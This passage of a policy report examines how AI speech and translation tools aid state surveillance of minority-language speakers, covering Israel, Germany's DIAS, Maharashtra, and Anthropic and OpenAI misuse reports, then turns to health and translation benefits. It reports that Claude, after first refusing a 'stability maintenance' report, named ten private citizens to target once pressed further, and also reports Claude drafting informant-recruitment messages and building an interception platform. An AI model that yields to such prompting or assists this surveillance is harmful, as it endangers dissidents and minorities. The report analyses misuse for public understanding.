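Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review on 15 August and said that its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its vice chair, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith wrote that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's story, including that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. The reviewers had examined Microsoft's own business records, not the customer's files,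 so they could confirm that the ministry used these services but not how many calls it had stored or what anyone did with them.

The withdrawal probably did little to stop the surveillance. According to Lawfare, Israeli news outlets quoted unnamed military officials as saying that the unit had expected the decision and backed up its data, and that the withdrawal had caused no operational damage. The Guardian's follow-up, summarised by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), reported that the unit had moved the data within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. The decision also would not obviously affect a model that the army had trained itself and could run on its own offline system.

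### Germany's dialect test for asylum seekers

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used a dialect recognition system called DIAS since 2017. Officials use it when an applicant over 14 has no identity papers, or has papers that look forged or improperly obtained. Juliane Beck explains the procedure in Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026). An official dials an internal number, and the applicant spends two to three minutes describing a picture over the phone in their mother tongue. The software analyses pronunciation, sentence structure and how often particular sounds occur, and compares the results with a statistical model of each dialect. It returns a list of probabilities, such as 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi.

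DIAS covers five groups of Arabic dialects (Maghrebi, Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi and Gulf) as well as Farsi and Dari, the forms of Persian spoken in Iran and Afghanistan. According to AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software*, the office added Farsi, Dari and Pashto in July 2022. It dropped Pashto nine months later. Much of the public information about the system comes from parliamentary questions and freedom-of-information requests, such as FragDenStaat's *BAMF's use of Language and Dialect Identification Assistance System (DIAS)*.

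Most of the training data came from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which also collected text for LORELEI. Its director, Mark Liberman, doubts that the newer additions can work. He said he was not an expert on Persian languages, but told AlgorithmWatch that no well-defined line separates a language from a dialect, and that trying to draw sharp boundaries between spoken Iranian Persian, Dari and Pashto was "probably pretty much hopeless". His objection is stronger for Iranian Persian and Dari, which are varieties of one language, than for Pashto, a separate language that Persian speakers cannot understand without learning it.

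The German government reported that DIAS recognised Arabic dialects correctly 80% of the time in 2017 and 87% in 2023, according to the Sussex Centre for Migration Research. In its reply to Beck's information request, the office said "up to 85%" for dialects generally. A university in Nuremberg evaluated DIAS in 2024, but nobody had published the results by June 2026, so outsiders cannot check the official figures. The Saarland-Groningen team identified Arabic dialects correctly 76% of the time on recordings of a different kind from its training data. The two tests differ too much to show that the German figure is wrong, but the team's result suggests that accuracy depends on how closely the test resembles real use.

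Even a correct result can mislead, because dialect boundaries do not follow national borders. People speak Levantine Arabic in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories, so that label cannot confirm that somebody is Syrian. Some dialects of eastern Syria resemble those of Iraq, so the test might correctly classify a Syrian from there as a speaker of Iraqi Arabic. An Afghan who grew up as a refugee in Iran may sound Iranian. Beck argues that officials can't easily exclude such cases in advance, since they use the test when they don't know where somebody comes from.

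The office says DIAS only supports decisions made by people. If the result contradicts an applicant's account, the interviewer can ask more pointed questions, and the office may later have outside linguists analyse a new, longer recording. The government also says the system speeds up cases and reduces fraud. These are reasonable aims, and the test could help an honest applicant without papers whose dialect matches their story.

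Verfassungsblog reports that the office could not say precisely how its staff weigh the software's result, and does not properly train them in the system's limits. Dialect is often the only reliable evidence of origin apart from the applicant's own statements, so even a "supporting" indication can be decisive. Applicants may object at their hearing, but they cannot find out how the software reached its result. As of June 2026, no court case on DIAS was pending.

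AlgorithmWatch lists Austria, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Greece, Switzerland and Lithuania as participants in a pilot project, but according to Beck, Germany was still the only country actively using such a system in 2026. Tech Policy Press reports that Turkey and several EU countries had tested the technology and decided it was not "mature enough".

### Maharashtra's plan to detect Bangladeshis by their speech

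In January 2026 Devendra Fadnavis, the chief minister of Maharashtra, announced that his government was developing an AI tool with the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay to identify people living illegally in the state. The tool would examine speech patterns, tone and word use to pick out suspected Bangladeshis and Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people from Myanmar. *Maharashtra, IIT Bombay Plans AI-Based Language Tool To Flag Suspected Bangladeshi Nationals* (Gupta, 2026) reported a budget of 30 million rupees and said that police would use the tool for initial screening. Fadnavis said it was about 60% reliable.

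The tool was not ready on schedule. Fadnavis said in January that it needed another six months. On 8 December 2026 he told the state assembly in writing that officials were taking steps to introduce a "Voice Recognition System" to identify illegal Bangladeshi citizens, as part of a police modernisation scheme. Prokerala's *No record of Rohingyas, Bangladeshis involved in drugs or trafficking in 2026* reports this reply, which is presumably about the same project. A headline in the Marathi newspaper Prahaar the same day presents the AI as already in use, but the reply describes preparation.

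Little else about the tool is public. When Scroll, an Indian news site, asked about it early in 2026, IIT Bombay and the state's top information technology official declined to answer. The information technology minister said that the chief minister's office was handling the project and that he did not know the finer details. The developers had not disclosed their training data.

Specialists told Scroll that the tool could not do what the government wanted. Nine districts of West Bengal, in India, border Bangladesh, and people on both sides speak alike. Adil Hossain, a political anthropologist, said that accent comes from geography, not religion. Somebody from Nadia in India will speak like somebody from Chuadanga, the Bangladeshi district opposite. Many people in the Barak Valley, in the Indian state of Assam, speak Sylheti, the dialect of Sylhet in Bangladesh. Gorky Chakraborty of the Institute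 of Development Studies in Kolkata added that millions moved to India at Partition in 1947 and around Bangladesh's independence in 1971, and have kept their way of speaking.

Arijit Mukherjee, an AI scientist, said that no unique marker separates the Bengali of India from that of Bangladesh, and that a credible tool would need thousands of recordings from each region. More recordings would help software distinguish the speech of Dhaka from that of Kolkata, but not the speech of Nadia from that of Chuadanga, where the difference the police are looking for is citizenship.

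The 60% figure would be alarming even without this problem. Fadnavis did not explain what it measured, but random guessing between two answers is right half the time. Suppose it means that the tool is right 60% of the time for both Indians and Bangladeshis. If police tested 10,000 Bengali speakers, of whom 500 were Bangladeshi citizens and the rest Indian, the tool would correctly flag 300 Bangladeshis and wrongly flag 3,800 Indians.

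| Accuracy | Bangladeshis flagged | Indians flagged | Share of flagged people who are Bangladeshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 300 | 3,800 | 7% |
| 85% | 425 | 1,425 | 23% |
| 95% | 475 | 475 | 50% |

At 60% accuracy, more than nine in ten of the people flagged would be Indian citizens. Even at 95% accuracy, which is implausible given the shared dialects, half would be citizens.

The government could reply that a flag only triggers a document check, which would clear the innocent. The Quint objects that this puts a judgment about someone's speech ahead of the evidence about their citizenship. Chakraborty said that migrant labourers who don't speak the local languages find it hard to prove who they are. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Citizenship at the Altar of Algorithms* argues that relying on an opaque algorithm would undermine the procedural fairness that Article 21 of the Indian constitution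 requires.

Police have already made this kind of mistake without AI. In June 2025 the Maharashtra police detained four Indian men from West Bengal, who were living near Mumbai, and forced them into Bangladesh. The authorities later brought them back. Deportations were also rising before the tool was ready. According to the chief minister's reply, the authorities deported 164 people from Mumbai in 2024, 1,061 in 2025 and 1,227 in the first ten months of 2026. The tool could lead police to stop and question more people, but the campaign does not depend on it.

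### Thinner evidence elsewhere

There is little public evidence of comparable systems in Russia, Pakistan, Ethiopia or Myanmar, although each has a history of conflict with minorities who speak smaller languages. The lack of evidence may partly reflect secrecy. Israel's project became public largely because an officer talked about it at a conference and other insiders spoke to reporters. Such disclosures are less likely where officials and journalists risk prison for them.

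+972 Magazine also reports that the CIA has built a ChatGPT-like tool for analysing public information and that British intelligence agencies are developing language models. It does not connect either project to a particular minority. Former American and British security officials said that Israel takes greater risks than their own countries do when using AI for intelligence analysis.

### What people say and how they say it

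The Israeli systems transcribe speech and search it for particular statements, subjects or people, while the German and Indian systems infer a speaker's origin. An asylum seeker in Germany could describe the picture wrongly without affecting the result, as long as they said enough to analyse. Chinese police bought iFlytek's voice-sample systems for a third task, recognising individual voices.

In content monitoring, a native speaker can settle many disputes by listening to the recording. If a transcript contains a threat, they can say whether the caller made it, though its meaning may still be open to argument. A recording cannot establish someone's citizenship, which has to be shown through documents, relatives, school records or detailed knowledge of a place. An accent is at best a reason to look for that evidence.

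Better speech recognition and translation should therefore steadily reduce errors in content monitoring. Origin inference can improve too, but it cannot separate people of different origins who speak alike. For these people, a more accurate dialect recogniser may do more harm than a poor one, because officials who have heard that it is 95% accurate may trust its results.

People can also avoid content monitoring more easily than accent monitoring. They can use a code word, change the subject or wait to speak in person, as Tibetans who avoid certain words on WeChat appear to do. An accent is much harder to change, so a Bengali labourer in Mumbai could come under suspicion while asking the price of rice.

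The two uses draw on much the same data. The Saarland-Groningen team entered two tasks in the same competition, one on identifying Arabic dialects and the other on transcribing them. Recordings labelled by region can help a hospital's speech recogniser transcribe what a patient from a village says. They can also help an intelligence agency transcribe calls, or a migration office judge whether an applicant really comes from that village.

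Content monitoring threatens people mainly through its scale, because software can examine millions of calls without the speakers ever knowing. The German test assesses one person at a time, and its danger depends on how much weight an official gives the result. An asylum seeker knows about the test and can dispute the result at a hearing, but a Palestinian in administrative detention may never learn which call led to the arrest, and so cannot point out any mistake the software made.

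## How much do public and commercial models add to what states already have?

Public and commercial models probably add little to what China or Israel can already do with the languages they monitor, because both have their own laboratories, speakers and data. The models could add much more for poorer states, though the best-documented case so far, in Mali, involved programming rather than translation. In the roughly one dozen relevant cases that Anthropic and OpenAI have published since early 2025, the operators mostly used American models to write software, analyse posts and draft reports. Neither company describes a model reading Uyghur, Tibetan or Mongolian for an operator.

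### What to compare

How much a model adds to a state's surveillance depends on what the state would otherwise use, including its own linguists, laboratories and recordings, and any other model it can download. A Chinese police bureau that lost access to Claude, for example, would probably switch to DeepSeek.

How much a public model adds depends on what the state already has. In the earlier hypothetical, 1,000 of 10 million daily messages are of interest. Suppose the state has ten reviewers, who can read 5,000 messages a day between them. If they pick messages at random, they find a relevant one about every second day. With a public model that finds 85% of the relevant messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, they find about 42 a day by reading a random selection of what it flags. But a state whose existing filter found 80% of the relevant messages, with the same false positive rate, was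 already finding about 40, so the public model adds only about two more a day.

Once several similar models are public, each new one adds almost nothing, and every developer can truthfully call its contribution negligible, even though the models together may have changed what a small police force can do. Comparing a model with what is already available is therefore better suited to deciding about one release than to judging the whole field.

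### Rich states and poor states

The argument that public and commercial models add little begins with the tools rich states already have. China, for example, has usable software for its larger minority languages. To prepare CMiLBench, a test of models in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur, Li and colleagues used the Chinese translation service NiuTrans to draft versions of existing tests in all three languages, and a separate program for each language to turn printed material into text. Linguists still had to correct the results.

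In *CUTE*, Zhuang and Sun (2025) describe a larger project at the same Minzu University centre, which has funding to monitor public opinion among minorities. They used machine translation to produce two 25-gigabyte collections of text in Chinese, Uyghur, Tibetan and English. Before starting, they had people assess the translation and concluded that it was nearly as good between Chinese and the two minority languages as between Chinese and English. Machine-translated text repeats the translation system's mistakes and probably contains little slang. But a laboratory that can produce this much of it depends less on text that volunteers or foreign researchers publish.

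States also hold data that nobody else has, such as the intercepted Palestinian conversations on which the Israeli army trained its Arabic model. Where software isn't good enough, a government can hire people, as Chinese companies do when they advertise for censors who read Tibetan.

Many governments have far fewer resources. A poor country may have dozens of minority languages and no money to build a system for each, but a free multilingual model covers hundreds. Meta's No Language Left Behind, for example, translates between Bambara, the most widely spoken language in Mali, and French, which Malian officials use at work. Its translations may be rough, but they could be good enough for searching.

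A government also keeps any open-weight model it has downloaded. The developer can release a safer version or change the licence, but cannot take back the copy.

These arguments mostly concern different governments, so both could be right. They conflict over states in between, such as Iran, which has capable engineers and several large minorities. How much public and commercial models add there depends on how long the security services would take to build the same tools alone.

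### What Claude did for surveillance operations

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026). Its surveillance chapter covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between January and July. The company could see what these users asked Claude to do, which outside researchers almost never can. It was less sure who the users were, and could see little of what they did with other software. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so the chapter doesn't show how common such use is.

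| Operation | What Claude did | Did language ability matter? |
|---|---|---|
| China: recruiting informants on Uyghurs in Syria | Profiled people, wrote and translated messages | Yes, in Syrian Arabic |
| China: dossiers on religious figures | Translated, summarised and filled in templates | Yes, in several unnamed languages |
| China: police and state security reports | Ran a monitoring program, wrote briefings, listed targets | Not clearly |
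| China: briefings on foreign news | Scored and reworded 15 to 30 or more articles a day | Probably, in foreign news |
| Commercial vendor: users in Iran and the Gulf | Sorted posts by location, politics and social group | Yes, probably in Persian and Arabic |
| Iran: two security units | Wrote software, analysed tweets | Mainly to save reading time |
| Mali: national interception platform | Designed and wrote software | No |

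Language ability mattered most in the operation against Uyghurs in Syria. A China-based user who knew no Arabic was trying to recruit informants with access to Uyghur fighters who had joined the new Syrian army. The user had already used other software to extract messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned these messages into Chinese-language profiles showing who was short of money, separated from family or disillusioned. The user also singled out people with relatives in Xinjiang, whom Chinese police could pressure.

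Claude then drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and checked the dialect and military vocabulary. It declined several other requests, including help with covert interrogation. Anthropic concludes that the user no longer needed native speakers or specialist staff.

The Chinese state has enough Arabic speakers to have run this operation without Claude. But Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor working for state security. A small contractor may not have an Arabic speaker, and so may gain a great deal from a model that adds little to the state as a whole.

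The religious dossiers covered Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Falun Gong, Tibetan Buddhist civil society and the Tibetan administration in exile. For each person, Claude filled in a template with the person's activities related to China, any scandals, and "grab handles", a Communist Party term for leverage. The operator told Claude to call the Tibetan administration "illegal" and "separatist". According to Anthropic, a unit that had once needed many teams of analysts had shrunk to one office, which produced thousands of investigations a month.

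Translation clearly helped that office, but Anthropic does not list Tibetan among the languages the office used. Tibetan organisations in exile publish a lot in English and Chinese, so someone could compile dossiers on their leaders without reading any Tibetan. It would be much harder to do the same for herders or monks in Tibet who write to each other in Tibetan.

The Chinese police and state security users mainly wanted help with analysis and paperwork. A municipal cyber police unit had Claude query a government surveillance database and write daily reports. A state security bureau asked about the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey and the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, then wrote up its method as a manual. In a third case, Claude refused to write a weekly "stability maintenance" report, but after further prompting it named ten private citizens to target for "control".

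Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units that it links with high confidence to paramilitary and domestic security bodies. One unit analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other used Claude to build a Firefox extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected the identities of social media users. Iranian officers can already read Persian, so Claude saved them time but did not help them understand a language they didn't know. It might help them with Kurdish or Balochi, but Anthropic's report describes no such use.

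### The platform in Mali

The best evidence that a commercial model can greatly help a poorer state comes from Mali. A single consultant, probably based in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a platform built for the state intelligence service. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can also recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards and produce a dossier on any phone number. At the consultant's request, the dossier feature does not require a warrant.

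Claude helped design and write this software but did not read the intercepted messages. A separate language model, running on the agency's own machines, writes the dossiers. Anthropic acknowledges that banning the consultant's account stopped the engineering help but left the platform running.

The report does not establish whether that local model can understand Bambara, Fula or Tamasheq. If it can, the agency could also search what people say. Even if it can't, much of the platform would still work, because call records and voice matching don't require understanding speech. In that case, Claude's contribution would have been to build a system to which someone could later add a better language model.

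Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) presents the report as a sign that the barriers to spying on dissidents and journalists are falling. That is a fair reading of the Malian case, where one person did work that would normally take a team. In China and Iran, the users mostly belonged to or worked for security services that were already watching the same communities, and AI made that surveillance easier to expand.

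### OpenAI's cases

OpenAI's reports also describe tools built with one model and run on another. *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) concerns accounts, probably from China, promoting a tool for monitoring foreign social media. According to their sales material, the tool would find calls to protest about human rights in China and pass them to the Chinese authorities. One user asked ChatGPT to debug the tool's code, which most often specified Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B for the analysis. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone deployed the tool.

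The same group used ChatGPT to translate screenshots of English documents, including announcements of Uyghur rights protests in Western cities. This again targeted Uyghurs without involving text in Uyghur. Llama 3.1 8B would have been a poor choice for reading Uyghur anyway, as it scored only 33 out of 100 on CMiLBench's foundation tasks in that language.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", but not with building it. The system would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by people the authorities classed as high-risk. It would need names and identity numbers but no knowledge of Uyghur. Another user wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe" that would scan for ethnic, religious and political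 content. A third asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia, and ChatGPT returned only public information that did not identify the organisers.

OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT for a concept for monitoring "key persons" online, and whose vocabulary suggested links to China's public security system. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on how to collect it. Any competent engineer could have given the same advice, so ChatGPT added almost nothing to the users' capabilities.

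The best evidence on what happens when a company refuses a request comes from a propaganda campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, after she had criticised human rights in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a status report indicating that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found matching posts online, but hardly anyone had engaged with them.

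According to the same user's reports, 300 people in one province worked on such operations and had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. The operations reportedly used locally run AI for monitoring, profiling and translation. OpenAI could not confirm the claims about particular models. If those claims are true, China's police already have substitutes for ChatGPT in the tasks where a commercial model might help with minority languages. A single refusal by ChatGPT would then make their work somewhat less convenient and perhaps reduce its quality.

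Still, these users chose American services even though Chinese ones were available and an American company might expose them. This suggests they found ChatGPT or Claude better for some tasks, or at least easier to use. It is weak evidence of how well the models handle different languages, because the users may have wanted them for writing good code or polished reports.

### What the benchmark lead is worth

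American models might also help Chinese agencies read minority languages better. On CMiLBench's foundation tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Flash beat the best Chinese model by about 20 points in Tibetan, 26 in Mongolian and 13 in Uyghur. Ryan and colleagues found that the Chinese state had funded its own models because commercial Chinese ones were weak in these languages, so a lead of this size could matter to its agencies.

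The inference is indirect. CMiLBench compared general-purpose models with each other and did not include whatever the state laboratory at Minzu University has built for monitoring. Its questions also do not resemble group chat messages. And although Gemini led overall, DeepSeek-V3.2 slightly outscored it in at least one task that monitoring needs, translating between Tibetan and Chinese. An agency that wanted to sort Tibetan posts and read them in Chinese might gain little by switching to Gemini.

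The need for secrecy also makes the lead of models such as Gemini and Claude less useful to states. To use them, an agency has to send its material to an American company's servers. That may be acceptable for public posts, but an intelligence service would hesitate to send intercepted calls or the names of its informants. It can avoid this by downloading a model and running it on its own computers, and the best open-weight model for Tibetan translation is Chinese.

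A direct test would run Gemini and the state's own model over the same few thousand real posts, labelled by native speakers, and compare how many relevant posts and how many harmless ones each flagged. Nobody has published such a comparison.

Li and colleagues used the companies' official interfaces to test commercial models, including Gemini and Claude, although Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. They were doing academic research, not surveillance, but if researchers at a state university can get access, a police contractor probably can too.

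### Do state laboratories use public data?

In 2019 Zaugg left open whether military and intelligence researchers use the datasets that academics and volunteers publish. *Towards Rehearsal-Free Multilingual ASR* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) partly answers this for speech. It describes how a team from Alibaba and Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an adapted Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech recogniser, to Uyghur and Tibetan. For Uyghur, the team used 250 hours of transcribed speech, about 100 hours of its own and the rest from two public collections, one of them the volunteer project Common Voice.

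The team did not need to retrain all of Whisper. A model of this kind consists largely of big tables of numbers. With a method called LoRA, the developer leaves each table W unchanged and adds a correction, so that the model uses

W + A × B

where A is a tall, narrow table and B a short, wide one. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, retraining it means adjusting a million numbers. If A has 8 columns and B has 8 rows, the developer adjusts only 16,000. Xu and colleagues got their best results with a variant that gives larger corrections to the tables where they help most.

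Before this training, the large version of Whisper had a word error rate of 99.9% on a Uyghur test, so it was useless. Afterwards the rate was 33.6%. A version about one-twentieth the size, small enough to run on a cheap computer, reached 37.8%. IARPA's Babel systems could search telephone calls at higher error rates than these, although conversation would be harder to transcribe than the Uyghur test, in which people read aloud. The training also made the models much worse at Mandarin.

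The experiment compares Whisper before and after tuning, so it doesn't show how well the team would have done with a Chinese speech model, or without the volunteers' recordings from Common Voice. Those recordings may have added little to the other public collection and the team's own recordings.

This case is more significant than ordinary academic reuse because Northwestern Polytechnical University is linked to China's defence industry. Murphy (2024), in *The Seven Sons of National Defense*, describes it as one of seven universities under the ministry that oversees that industry. All seven are on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to them. Murphy also warns against treating all their work as military and advises judging each project separately. Some of the Chinese test recordings in this project came from a voice assistant product, which suggests a commercial purpose. The paper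 shows that a defence-linked university has used public Uyghur recordings and an American model, but not that any police force has the result.

For text, the evidence of state reuse is weaker. In *MC²*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023) at Peking University published what was then the largest open collection of text in Tibetan, Uyghur, Kazakh and Mongolian, to help models understand these languages. Others have reused it. *FTibSuite* (2026), for example, used it to train a Tibetan model that can also interpret images, but that is not evidence of surveillance. The Minzu University centre took some of CMiLBench's questions from MiLiC-Eval, a public test by several of the same Peking University researchers, but used them to test models, not to train one.

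There is no comparable public evidence that state laboratories have trained on FLORES. They would have little reason to, since it is a small test set.

Public text may also matter less than public models. *From Curated Data to Scalable Models* (2025) found so little Tibetan in open multilingual collections that its team assembled a new Tibetan collection. The team then continued training Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 on this text instead of building a language model from scratch. Withholding the little Tibetan in public collections would hardly have slowed the team, but the project would have cost far more without a free model to start from.

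Zhuang and Sun made the CUTE dataset and the models trained on it public, so a Tibetan or Uyghur developer abroad can in turn use material from a centre that has funding to monitor their community.

### Which states and which releases matter most

The largest gains probably go to governments that can already collect calls and messages but have few engineers or trusted linguists. Mali is one example, and its platform shows that one determined contractor may be enough. States with strong laboratories gain less overall, but the gains vary within each state. A municipal police unit or small contractor in China may have no access to the models at Minzu University, and can gain much more from a commercial service than the central government does.

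Among public and commercial models, open-weight ones seem to matter most for reading private communications, because an agency can adapt them and run them on its own machines. The material stays secret, and no company can see the misuse or end it. Closed models such as Claude are often more capable and can do more of the engineering, but using them leaves a record, which is the only reason the public knows about Lakana 360. The company can also cut off the user, though this works poorly once the software is finished.

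Transcribed recordings of ordinary conversation probably come next, because only a state that intercepts calls can easily collect conversation in bulk. Even then, it has to pay people to transcribe the recordings. Benchmarks help an agency choose a model, but the agency could learn much the same by testing several models on its own files.

The language matters as much as the type of release. Another Uyghur speech recogniser would add little for Chinese police, who can already use domestic suppliers, but the first usable one for Tamasheq could greatly expand what Mali's intelligence service can do. By this measure, Meta's Omnilingual ASR, which anyone can download, may deserve the most attention of any release because it added so many languages that had no speech recogniser. No public evidence shows that a government has used it for surveillance, but if an agency ran it offline, Meta would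 have no account to ban and nobody outside the agency would see any prompts to report.

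## What do speakers gain when AI works in their language?

The best-measured gains are in health. In a Rwandan test, language models answered health workers' questions in Kinyarwanda better than local doctors and nurses did, for less than a cent per answer. Evidence for other uses is weaker, because projects usually count users, downloads or translated pages rather than measure whether people became healthier, better off or better educated. Some of the clearest benefits came from recorded messages and printed books, which need little or no AI.

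### Health advice

Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, who provide basic care with limited training. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 of these workers to record questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. Local nurses accepted 5,609 of the questions, many of them about malaria, pregnancy and newborn babies. General practitioners, senior nurses and five language models then answered them, and experts graded answers to about 500 questions, scoring each answer out of 5 on 11 criteria.

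Google's Gemini 2 scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners. When the team asked 105 of the questions in Kinyarwanda instead of English, four of the five models scored an average of 0.15 points lower but still scored higher than the clinicians. The fifth, a medical model called Meditron-70B, produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda. An answer in Kinyarwanda cost US$0.0044, compared with $5.43 from a general practitioner and $3.80 from a nurse, although the clinicians' fees were probably higher than in normal practice.

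The graders seemed to prefer the models' long, structured answers to the clinicians' brief ones, which often left out something important. The questions were also cleaner than real ones, because health workers recorded them in quiet places in a set format and linguists corrected the transcripts. A worker dictating beside a crying child would get more errors from the speech recogniser, and probably worse advice.

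The test also did not follow any patients. Good advice helps only if the health worker follows it and the clinic has the medicine. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to test models on recordings of real consultations in two other Rwandan districts. That would show how well the models handle ordinary speech, though a trial comparing patients' health would be stronger evidence.

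Checking the answers could cost far more than producing them. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that if each of Rwanda's health workers asked one question every working day, expert review would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the rate the researchers paid their graders.

### Hospital instructions

Written instructions for patients need to be more accurate than advice to a health worker, because a parent at home may have nobody to ask when a sentence makes no sense. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared translations by professionals and by a Microsoft system of 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families. Both translated the instructions into four languages. Other translators then scored 148 short sections without knowing who or what had produced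 each version. The table shows the share of sections with an error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

| Language | Microsoft's system | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

One faulty translation told parents to check the position of a "test tube" before each feed, instead of a feeding tube that runs through the nose. Another left out an instruction to take rescue medicine. Plentiful data did not guarantee safe translations into Chinese, but the Somali translations were much worse.

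The realistic alternative to machine translation is often no translation. Professional translations usually take several days, and emergency patients go home sooner. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey et al., 2026) cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received instructions in it. For a Spanish speaker, a machine translation would clearly be better than English text they cannot read. But a Somali translation with a serious error in nearly every section could be worse than nothing, because the family cannot tell which instructions are wrong.

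Hospitals can avoid part of the problem without better AI. Of the 34 sets in Seattle, 27 came entirely from templates. Professionals could translate the common templates once, which would leave only the personal remarks to translate each day.

Newer or different software may also help. The Seattle hospital chose a dedicated translation system over a large language model, partly because its staff feared that a language model would invent things. Wu and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in September 2024 on four sets of emergency instructions. In Albanian, Copilot and Google Translate each made potentially harmful errors in two of the sets, while ChatGPT-4 made none. Four short texts are too few to show that a system is safe, but the results give hospitals a reason to test language models before ruling them out.

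Errors are easier to fix in conversation, because people can repeat or rephrase what went wrong. *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* tested Google Translate as a spoken interpreter in 2023. The software made more mistakes on the first attempt, but eventually interpreted 83.5% of paragraphs correctly in Urdu and 95.4% in French. Repeating or rephrasing only helps if somebody notices the mistake. According to *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care, even imperfect interpretation often reassures patients, while clinicians worry about errors. Patients may be reassured partly because they cannot tell what the software got wrong.

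### Farming, disaster warnings and school

A farmer who gets the name of a pest or the dose of a pesticide wrong can lose a season's crop, so farming advice needs accurate terms even if the grammar is poor. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes a system in Ghana that drafts a diagnosis for an agricultural officer to check. In a survey of 36 farmers, most estimated that the service had helped them save most of their yield, and they strongly agreed that the officer's check increased their trust. These self-reported estimates are weak evidence of larger harvests. The farmers also asked for support for Twi, one of Ghana's main languages, and for a way to ask questions by voice, so any gains so far came with little help from local-language AI.

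In a disaster, AI translation helps more with sorting requests for help than with issuing warnings. A warning must give the right place, time and direction of escape, since a mistake can send people towards a flood. But the same warning goes to thousands of people, so a native speaker can check it in a few minutes, and an agency can prepare standard warnings years ahead. When thousands of people write back, relief workers have to sort their requests, and rough translations are good enough for that. The service must still cover the right languages. *Prospective Acceptability and Usability of a WhatsApp Chatbot for Epidemic Response*, a study of a chatbot that Malawi used during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that the chatbot offered only Chichewa and English, which limited access for people who spoke other languages.

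Translated textbooks can be corrected before classes use them, but any error that remains misleads every class that uses the book. Chandrasekhar (2026), in *How AI is giving Indians the right to learn their own language*, writes that the state-backed Anuvadini Foundation translated more than 700 school textbooks into Indian regional languages within three months. Chandrasekhar writes on behalf of the foundation, and the figure doesn't show whether children learn more with the books. Researchers would need to compare the test results of classes with and without them. The books also help only where teachers can teach in the language.

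### Asylum claims and public services

Asylum cases demand more accurate translation than almost any other use, because officials look for small contradictions between an applicant's statements. Rest of World, a technology news site, reported in 2023 on a Pashto-speaking refugee whose asylum claim an American court had rejected. She had told interviewers that she went through one event alone, but her written statement seemed to say that others were with her, because a translation tool had changed "I" to "we". Such an error would hardly affect an automatic score of translation quality, but it can lead to deportation. A lawyer can reasonably use machine translation to find the relevant page among hundreds of documents, but a human translator should check anything that goes before a judge.

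Finding out about a welfare scheme needs less precision. Someone who learns roughly what a programme offers can ask an official for the details, and an error may waste only a bus fare. An error about eligibility or a deadline is more serious, because a poor family can lose the benefit.

These questions also reveal private details about the person asking, such as debts, illnesses or a missing identity document. ABA Journal reports that Jugalbandi, an Indian chatbot that answers questions about government programmes, deletes phone numbers and other personal identifiers after 24 hours. It also removes identifying details before a question reaches the language model. Not every service does this, and many users do not know to check. *Translation and data ethics* describes migrants from Myanmar working in Thailand who struggled with online translation because of keyboard problems and unpredictable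 results. They also knew little about the privacy risks of giving personal information to a free service.

The poorest speakers may not be online to use even a bad translation tool. The same source cites estimates that 2.2 billion people are offline and that only 14% of rural residents in low-income countries use the internet.

### The Gondi project and what followed

Between two and three million people in central and southern India speak Gondi, but there is little to read, watch or hear in it. *Learnings from Technological Interventions in a Low Resource Language* (Mehta, Diddee and colleagues, 2022) describes several years of work by Microsoft Research, Gondi volunteers and CGNet Swara, an Indian citizen-journalism organisation. The project produced a dictionary, children's books, a translation model and a telephone service.

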